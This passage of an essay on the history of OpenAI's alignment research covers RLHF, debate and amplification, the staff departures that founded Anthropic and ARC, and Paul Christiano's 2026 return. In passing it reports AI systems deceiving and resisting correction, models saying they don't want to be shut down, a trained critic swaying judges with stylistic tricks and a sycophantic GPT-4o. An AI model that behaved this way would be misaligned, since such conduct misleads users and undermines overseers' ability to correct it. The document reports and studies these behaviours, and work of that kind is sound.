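In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled a similar plan, which was to finish preference training on language in the first half of 2018 and have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He wrote that both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He said he had started with something so basic because, before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong once it worked. He considered using a program in place of people for the first experiments, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

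Christiano wrote this while defending RLHF against critics, so he had a reason to present it as a step towards something better. But Irving had described the same order of work in 2019, well before ChatGPT. It is harder to tell how the group divided its time and money between projects. Most of the public explanations come from Christiano, Irving and Barnes, while the people who did much of the engineering said far less about strategy.

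### How much an algorithm has to survive

Irving described two ways to work on AI safety. Researchers can solve specific problems, such as how to stop a system from taking irreversible actions, and combine the solutions later. Or they can propose an algorithm that might solve the whole problem, expect it to fail, and use the failures to find what is missing. He and Christiano both preferred the second approach, but they wanted different things from the algorithm.

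Christiano set out his standard in *My research methodology* (2021). He called an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. He would propose a training method, then try to tell a plausible, though not necessarily likely, story in which the method produced such an AI or worked so much worse than unsafe methods that nobody would use it. If he could tell one, he changed the method.

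Christiano applied this to imitative generalization, the proposal to search for a guidebook that helps people predict data. Suppose the best guidebook describes the world entirely in terms of atoms, and predicts a video by reading it off the simulated computer that stores it. Explaining how the atoms relate to people or cameras would make the guidebook more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave out what people most need to know. He then noticed that this story was inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains that same computer. He kept the objection because a simpler model built from unfamiliar concepts would cause the same problem.

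Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than measuring how it behaves, and a method that holds up in every imagined failure scenario should work whatever future AI looks like. Christiano put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter. He therefore wanted theoretical and applied work to continue in parallel, and expected the applied work to be far larger in the end.

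In the comments, Christiano said that Irving had never been as worried as Christiano was about the limits of amplification and debate. He attributed this partly to Irving's "more typical perspective" of wanting something good enough to work in practice. Irving's own statements in 2019 fit this description. He would have been content if debate worked for a broad class of questions and could identify the questions it didn't work for, since he believed people could safely postpone many of the hardest ethical decisions.

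Christiano had put theory aside for several years to help get applied work going. When he returned to theory, he denied that it was because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready. He knew plenty of people who thought he had been wrong both to leave theory when he did and to go back to it.

Wei Dai asked Christiano why he wasn't more pessimistic, given that cryptographic systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe in advance the attacks that the proofs miss, but the people building the systems don't care enough to deal with them. He said he might change his mind if he studied cases where the analysis had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

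The discovery of obfuscated arguments supports both the experimental and the theoretical approach. Christiano wrote that the problem "should have been obvious in advance", but that too many things might have been broken to give each one enough attention. The group learned from the debates about physics which theoretical worry to take seriously. Theory helped again in 2026, when Li and colleagues proved that no protocol of a certain kind can avoid the problem. Experiments became the official strategy at OpenAI. In August 2022 the company described its approach to alignment as iterative and empirical, meaning that it would try to align very capable systems and learn from what failed.

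### People as debaters, or models

When Irving proposed debates between people in 2019, nobody on the project had run such experiments, which is partly why he and Askell appealed to social scientists. He was also working on language models at the time, so he saw experiments with people and experiments with models as complementary.

In April 2021, Barnes gave Filan another reason for using people in the debates. She said the detailed rules were, in one sense, "basically totally irrelevant". The team changed them to find out which problems new rules could fix and which were deeper. She wasn't sure that many of the lessons about rules would carry over directly to amplification, which she expected the eventual method to resemble. Her doubt weakens the case for using debates between people as an easy test of amplification, although a deep problem such as obfuscated arguments did carry over.

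Filan asked her how the research might turn out to have done harm. She said it might look good in theory and in experiments with people but prove impractical, while researchers in an "ivory tower" neglected small improvements to real models. She was describing a possibility, not criticizing her colleagues.

Christiano later gave a reason to think the opposite mistake was more likely. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said he had expected debate and decomposition to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He was off by a factor of about 100, which would put the threshold above the largest version of GPT-3. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work on RLHF. If debate and decomposition weren't going to work until models were much larger, the group could have left RLHF to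 others and worked on methods that were effective at a smaller scale.

Debates between people required no model and had already revealed problems with ambiguity and obfuscation. But they couldn't show everything that happens when a model trains on a very large number of verdicts. For example, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to sway the judge with stylistic tricks, a habit that people are unlikely to develop over a limited number of games.

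### Debate or amplification as the main bet

Irving favored debate partly because he feared that amplification would waste too much effort breaking questions down, and that developers would then choose faster and less safe methods. He told his interviewer that he couldn't offer "a great argument for optimism about amplification". He also liked that debate is a game between two players with opposite interests. An algorithm can find the best strategies for small games of this kind in polynomial time, but no such algorithm is known for games with more players or partly overlapping interests. Machine learning had also done best at two-player games in which both sides can see everything.

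Barnes was first drawn to debate because it seemed close to the best anyone could hope for. She said that if two equally matched debaters argue and people don't favor the truth even slightly, "we're kind of screwed overall".

Christiano's main method was amplification, but he saw an advantage in debate. An error deep in a tree of subquestions might never come up while a model trains by amplification, whereas a debater has a reason to steer towards it. He was less convinced by the debate paper's suggestion that short statements would help protect a judge from manipulation. He thought they would help but not solve the problem, and he called the paper's wording a compromise that was not far from his own view.

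Researchers didn't have to choose only one approach. Barnes described a mixture in which a person judges a short debate with help from an earlier version of the model. The book project later used the central step of amplification, but its results were too mixed to settle the question.

By 2026 researchers were studying debate more actively than amplification, which they mostly cited as an early proposal. They had new debate protocols and some success in training models. This supports Irving's bet only modestly. Kenton and colleagues got only a small gain in accuracy from a critic, and most of the training worked without the long exchanges that the 2018 theory relied on. A critic that helps a judge evaluate an answer is also close to what Christiano wanted from AI assistants.

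### Did RLHF make AI arrive sooner?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Some people who worried about AI now thought the group's most successful method had done harm. Christiano published his defense of it on 25 January 2023.

He argued that it is hard to interest people in the failures of a method nobody has built, and that researchers learn more about those failures by studying a real system. Debate and similar proposals also have to learn from expensive human judgments, so they need the same techniques as RLHF. He didn't think all work on RLHF counted as progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to show that a project addressed an important failure.

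Critics answered that RLHF had made chatbots good enough to sell. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He was especially worried that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other.

At first Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, including spending inside large companies, and Christiano was probably happy to accept it on that definition. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had brought forward the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

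They disagreed more about how much of this was due to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought people were mainly reacting to a free and convenient product that showed how much language models had improved. OpenAI had trained one recent model by imitation and its successor with RLHF, and he considered the difference between them real but modest. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might matter more for preventing bad answers than for producing good ones, and that companies care about preventing bad answers when they decide whether to release a product.

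Then Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was sometimes aggressive towards users. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot trained without RLHF wasn't commercially viable, relying on Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano instead thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

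Feedback beat imitation in both the group's Reddit and book projects, which suggests that Christiano was too dismissive of the difference between the two methods. However, neither result shows how many people would have used a ChatGPT trained only by imitation.

Christiano also defended the work by arguing that someone else would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He thought John Schulman, an OpenAI founder whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

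One commenter tried to turn Christiano's argument against him, saying that the work achieved nothing for safety if others would have done it anyway, and sped up dangerous technology if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner" matters, and that the costs have to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply to the claim that the work achieved nothing, but the same reasoning applies to products, because if he brought the safety benefits forward, he also brought forward the commercial ones.

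In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not one of the top ten. He estimated that his work had sped it up by a few days. He thought the stronger criticism was that safety researchers had helped train large language models in the first place.

Christiano also doubted that a delay would have been worth much. He argued that holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden change. He compared holding them back to opposing a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. A commenter pointed out that a delay would be better if people then agreed not to rush, but Christiano's argument rests on the assumption that they wouldn't.

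Later developments haven't settled how much difference the group made. Direct preference optimization and verifiable rewards show that RLHF in its original form wasn't the only way forward. But their inventors already knew that RLHF worked, so these methods aren't evidence of how long the field would have taken without it.

### Does RLHF hide problems?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches a model to avoid whatever looks bad to people. Critics fear that this hides problems without fixing them, giving developers a false sense of security. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and can also deliberately train a model with a weak supervisor and have a stronger one check the results. He thought that without RLHF, developers would have tried many cruder ways to cover up the same faults.

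Some commenters thought it would be safer to use a pretrained model with carefully chosen prompts, because RLHF changes the model's picture of the world in ways nobody understands. Part of their evidence was a model whose answers had become strangely uniform, but another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained that model by imitation rather than RLHF. Anthropic had found that models trained with RLHF often said they didn't want to be shut down, but large pretrained models said much the same. These examples are weak evidence that RLHF is worse than the alternatives, though they don't show that it is harmless.

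The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a better example of how training for approval can go wrong. It also supports part of Christiano's reply, since users could see the flattery and OpenAI could respond. The debate experiments of 2026 are more worrying, because Kenton and colleagues needed an answer key to notice that a model trained without a critic was getting worse, and OpenAI's team had set out to supervise work for which nobody has an answer key.

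## The departures of 2020–2021 and the founding of Anthropic and ARC

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. He and a group of colleagues, many of whom had worked on GPT-3, then founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI. Christiano left at the end of January 2021 and started ARC, a nonprofit that at first consisted of him alone. Most of the oversight team stayed, and Christiano gave his own reasons for leaving, though from outside the departures could look like a single walkout by OpenAI's safety researchers.

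### Who left and when

Irving had left before any of them. He was still at the company in April 2019, when *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) listed four safety teams: Reflection, Clarity, Foresight and Robustness. Later that year he worked on the debates between people. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reports that he spent two years at OpenAI, and he had joined by May 2018, so he probably left between late 2019 and the middle of 2020. By January 2021 he was at DeepMind, where Gleave, then an intern, worked with him on language reward models.

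| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Probably late 2019 to mid-2020 | Irving leaves OpenAI |
| December 2020 | OpenAI tells its staff that Amodei is leaving |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Most of the others in Amodei's group leave |
| End of January 2021 | Christiano leaves |
| 27 April 2021 | Christiano announces ARC |
| May 2021 | Anthropic introduces itself, with $124 million from investors |

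OpenAI's public statement named only Dario Amodei and mentioned "a handful" of colleagues. Forum readers identified the others in the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Jack Clark and Chris Olah had announced their own departures on Twitter, and Gwern reported that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Benjamin Mann had also left. According to their LinkedIn profiles, Daniela Amodei (Dario's sister) left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. That makes nine people besides Dario Amodei, some of whom left after the statement came out. At least one other person, Jacob Jackson, left around the same time for an unrelated project.

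None of the seven people on the Reflection team in autumn 2020 is on this list. The people who left with Amodei had mostly built language models, measured how they scale, studied their inner workings or worked on policy. Askell had the closest connection to the oversight research, since she and Irving had written a paper arguing that debate should be tested with people.

### OpenAI's explanation and Amodei's

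OpenAI gave no reason for Amodei's departure, but said the people leaving had told it that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". That describes their plans, which may not be why they left. The tone was friendly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to working with them, and Amodei told a staff meeting that he was proud of what they had done together. He added that people who shared the goal of safe AI had to cooperate, wherever they worked.

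The rest of the announcement gives a better idea of what the two sides may have disagreed about. OpenAI put research, products and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati, and Altman described making AI safer as a key part of her job. Murati's approach was to use the models carefully in products and learn about safety from doing so. She also promised that OpenAI would keep publishing research unrelated to its immediate product goals. Anyone who wanted research to guide OpenAI's work would probably have had less freedom under this arrangement. But OpenAI may have reorganized because Amodei was leaving, in which case the new structure can't explain why he left.

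The remark about products soon went out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked putting ads in a chatbot, as OpenAI had decided to do. Fortune (2026) quotes Altman's reply that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". Anthropic's founders either had no strong objection to selling AI in 2020 or later changed their minds.

Another account fits later events better. Drew writes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the Amodeis left over differences about how to run an AI startup when the technology was advancing so fast and carried such risks. This also fits what Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 about his group's belief that scaling alone wasn't enough. It helps explain why they might have wanted their own company, but it doesn't identify anything they asked OpenAI to do that OpenAI refused.

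### Power and credit

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a more personal account of the split, Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, which described how Amodei had stepped up his attacks on Altman, his former boss. In the version that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, Hagey says that Amodei and his co-founders left over concerns about safety, but also over "more classic corporate issues such as power and credit". The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* likewise finds plenty of evidence in the investigation for the safety explanation, along with personal slights and a constant feeling of being overlooked.

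Much of the conflict was between Amodei and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders and now its president. The Decoder traces their differences to 2016, when Amodei joined, and says they later fought over control of the language model projects. Amodei apparently tried to minimize Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also felt left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

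In one of the worst confrontations, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's retelling of the Journal's account, Altman summoned the two Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of scheming against him by getting colleagues to complain to the board. Another executive joined them and denied knowing anything about it. Altman then denied having made the accusation, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

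This scene is hard to reconcile with the warm announcement of December 2020, but companies rarely make disputes public when a senior person resigns, so the announcement is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. However, outsiders can't check what people said in a private meeting, and the Amodeis and Altman now run rival companies.

The fight over who controlled GPT-3 doesn't show that safety was an excuse. Someone who expected language models to become dangerous would care a great deal about who controlled them, but so would someone who was merely ambitious. Amodei already had influence, since he reportedly had half or more of OpenAI's computing power for GPT-3. By Hagey's account, he felt he lacked recognition and access. He and his colleagues most likely left because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders, both for how they might handle powerful AI and for how they had treated people. The public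 evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

### Court evidence and exit agreements

Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, later sued the company, and the case has produced some sworn testimony. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* covers questioning on 1 October 2025, when Sutskever confirmed that he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned. According to Drew, Sutskever also testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI after the dismissal. A merger could have put Amodei in charge of the company he had left three years earlier. The testimony is better evidence about 2023 than about 2020, and Drew explains why the Amodeis left as background, without quoting the testimony.

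An April 2025 filing by twelve former OpenAI employees in Musk's case matters more for judging what people said when they left. Fortune (2025) reports a declaration by Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's requirement that departing staff sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements.

Markov works for a competitor, which is a reason for caution about the accusation, but there is little doubt that the agreements existed. Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen one. It forbade former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped these terms in 2024, after Piper's reporting.

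Christiano has confirmed that he signed the standard agreement, although he disagrees with some outside readings of its legal and practical meaning. He has also said he holds no OpenAI equity and held none when he joined the US government. Others who left around the same time may have been under similar terms. If so, their silence about OpenAI or praise for it in 2021 doesn't show that they were content.

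### Christiano's reasons and the start of ARC

In a public question-and-answer session that began three days after he announced ARC, Christiano said he had left OpenAI mainly because he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical problems. He had generally expected to return to that work at some point, and he thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for it.

When asked why so many people had left at once, he was reluctant to speak for the others. He said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence", though several real coincidences were also involved. Many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had left, so he had less to gain by staying and more to gain from talking to people elsewhere. The departures had also unsettled the company's safety work, and he felt it was a good time to change his team's management. He added that this last reason "might have been a rationalization".

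So Amodei's departure affected the timing of Christiano's more than the reasons for it. Christiano's account contains no complaint about OpenAI, but the exit agreement makes that weaker evidence. His account is also supported by what he did. He had already made the case for theory in March 2021, and he spent the rest of the year on it when he could easily have taken another job building or training large models.

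He also still believed in the applied work. He thought AI developers might fail at alignment by doing a poor job under pressure, even if the problem wasn't especially hard, and that the best protection was a strong team working on the best current models. If alignment did need big new ideas, the same kind of team would have to test and adopt them. He still recommended the company to people who wanted to do this work, and mentioned DeepMind and Google as reasonable alternatives.

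Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, described ARC as a nonprofit for research on intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. He had spent the months since January planning, doing some theoretical research and taking time off. He saw a good chance that the research would bring big improvements within a few years and that leading laboratories would adopt them. He wanted to build a small team and later try the resulting methods on real models.

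He thought there was about a 50% chance that someone could develop an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks on paper as if it should just work. He said people usually doubted this would happen but were enthusiastic about him trying.

One participant asked him to imagine that a century later his research had clearly done harm, and to say what had gone wrong. He thought the most likely explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work, and the next was that he had persuaded others of wrong conclusions. He also listed giving "social cover" to irresponsible projects that wanted to look as if they were contributing to alignment, which would make it harder for the world to block them. People raised a similar worry about him five years later, when he rejoined OpenAI as a director of its nonprofit.

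### What stayed at OpenAI

In the forum discussion of Amodei's departure, one participant said their view of OpenAI would depend heavily on what happened to Christiano and his team. After news that Christiano had also left, the participant wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI. Someone replied that Jan Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team.

Leike had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from preferences while at DeepMind. He was still there in 2019, when he supervised Gleave in an earlier internship on evaluating reward models. By the end of April 2021 he was running Christiano's old team at OpenAI, and Christiano said that OpenAI had also started some similar efforts. Christiano said he knew less about the work there than he used to, but he was tentatively enthusiastic about what he could see from outside.

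The team lost its leader but kept most of its researchers and its main line of work. Five of Christiano's six colleagues on the 2020 team, Wu, Ouyang, Ziegler, Stiennon and Lowe, co-wrote the paper on summarizing books in September 2021. Wu, Ouyang and Lowe also worked on InstructGPT. The work that needed large models and many paid labelers therefore continued at OpenAI, which had both.

The theoretical work moved to ARC. By April 2021 Barnes and Christiano had moved on from their debates between people, and Irving took the idea of debate to DeepMind. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), the host asked what had happened to debate, and Irving answered that he was "still doing that stuff" and building up towards it. He had broadened the goal to finding any protocol in which people and machines discuss a problem and reach answers that people would still endorse after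 reflection.

OpenAI kept fewer of these people over time. After Anthropic launched, a commenter in the forum discussion said that 90% of the people mentioned there were working for the new company, and that a few others from OpenAI's safety work had joined them. Leike also moved to Anthropic in 2024.

### Anthropic, METR and the Alignment Research Center since

Amodei is still Anthropic's chief executive. The company presents itself as safer than its rivals, above all OpenAI, and Hagey reports that people inside it talk about being the "healthy alternative". Anthropic therefore benefits commercially if people believe its founders left OpenAI over safety. This is another reason to treat the founders' later accounts with some care, although it doesn't make them false.

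ARC started a project called ARC Evals to test what AI models can do and whether they might be dangerous. The project later became an independent organization, METR, under Barnes. Christiano was a technical adviser and board member at METR but is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. He went into government, at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Paul Christiano*, a profile for the research training program MATS, he still describes himself as ARC's executive director and an adviser to CAISI.

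### Irving's route through government

Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team before joining the UK AI Security Institute in April 2024 as a research director, and he later became its chief scientist. He left in 2026 for family reasons and moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area, but planned to remain an adviser.

Working in government changed his mind about where safety research should be done. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up technical research for policy advice, because he assumed that most of the research he cared about was better done inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". Some experiments need a company's largest models, but he found that safety teams inside companies tend to follow a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at these companies should move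 to governments or nonprofits, where fewer people do such work and each one adds more. He thought it would probably be bad if they all left together.

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded to work on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. He and his colleagues first called it Sequent, but changed the name two weeks after the launch because a friend's startup was already using it. The founding team listed in *Resolution* includes Jacob Pfau and others from the UK institute, plus researchers from Timaeus, an organization that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving.

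Irving's case for Resolution resembles Christiano's reason for leaving OpenAI. Irving says that the AI companies do hardly any theory, and he wants a large organization to work on it, including complexity theory and scalable oversight. Christiano started alone in 2021, but Irving plans to have AI systems do much of the work. He expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. That reasoning applies only once somebody has a mathematical model that captures what matters about future AI.

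Irving also remembers disagreeing with Amodei about alignment in 2018 or 2019, while both were at OpenAI. Amodei argued that if researchers trained a model on plenty of good behavior and then scaled it up, the good behavior would carry over. Irving expected something to change once models passed human ability, because none of the training data would come from that range. He has since seen smaller versions of the problem. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind had a chatbot called Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems.

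This is Irving's recollection, about seven years later, of an argument with someone who now runs a company. Sparrow was also a weak model by current standards, and better models may generalize better, as his interviewer suggested. Irving agreed that they might but didn't want to rely on it. If he remembers the argument correctly, the people at OpenAI who worried about AI already disagreed about how much good behavior would persist as models scaled, well before they split into separate organizations.

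### Christiano's return

On 9 September 2026, news came that Christiano was rejoining OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation is the better source on its own appointment, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has the same arrangement. Axios also writes about Christiano's government post in the past tense, while the Foundation says he still holds it and, in that role, will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

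The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can replace them, so the distinction between the boards matters less than it might. Under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the committee can also formally require safety measures, including halting the release of a model. It is less clear how readily it would use that power against the company's wishes.

Christiano said that by joining OpenAI he was neither endorsing nor criticizing its safety practices. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these figures were his own judgment and not the output of a model. He had left in 2021 partly because OpenAI was a poor place for theory. He returned because he thought the company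 could significantly reduce the danger if its leaders acted well, and that he might help them do so.

Some safety researchers were dismayed. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that this affiliation had led people to behave with less integrity in the past, and that Christiano would no longer be free to speak honestly about AI companies. Others thought it reasonable for some people to give up some freedom to speak publicly in exchange for influence inside powerful institutions, as long as others stayed independent. Christiano advised outsiders to judge OpenAI, and every other AI developer, by behavior and results they can verify themselves.
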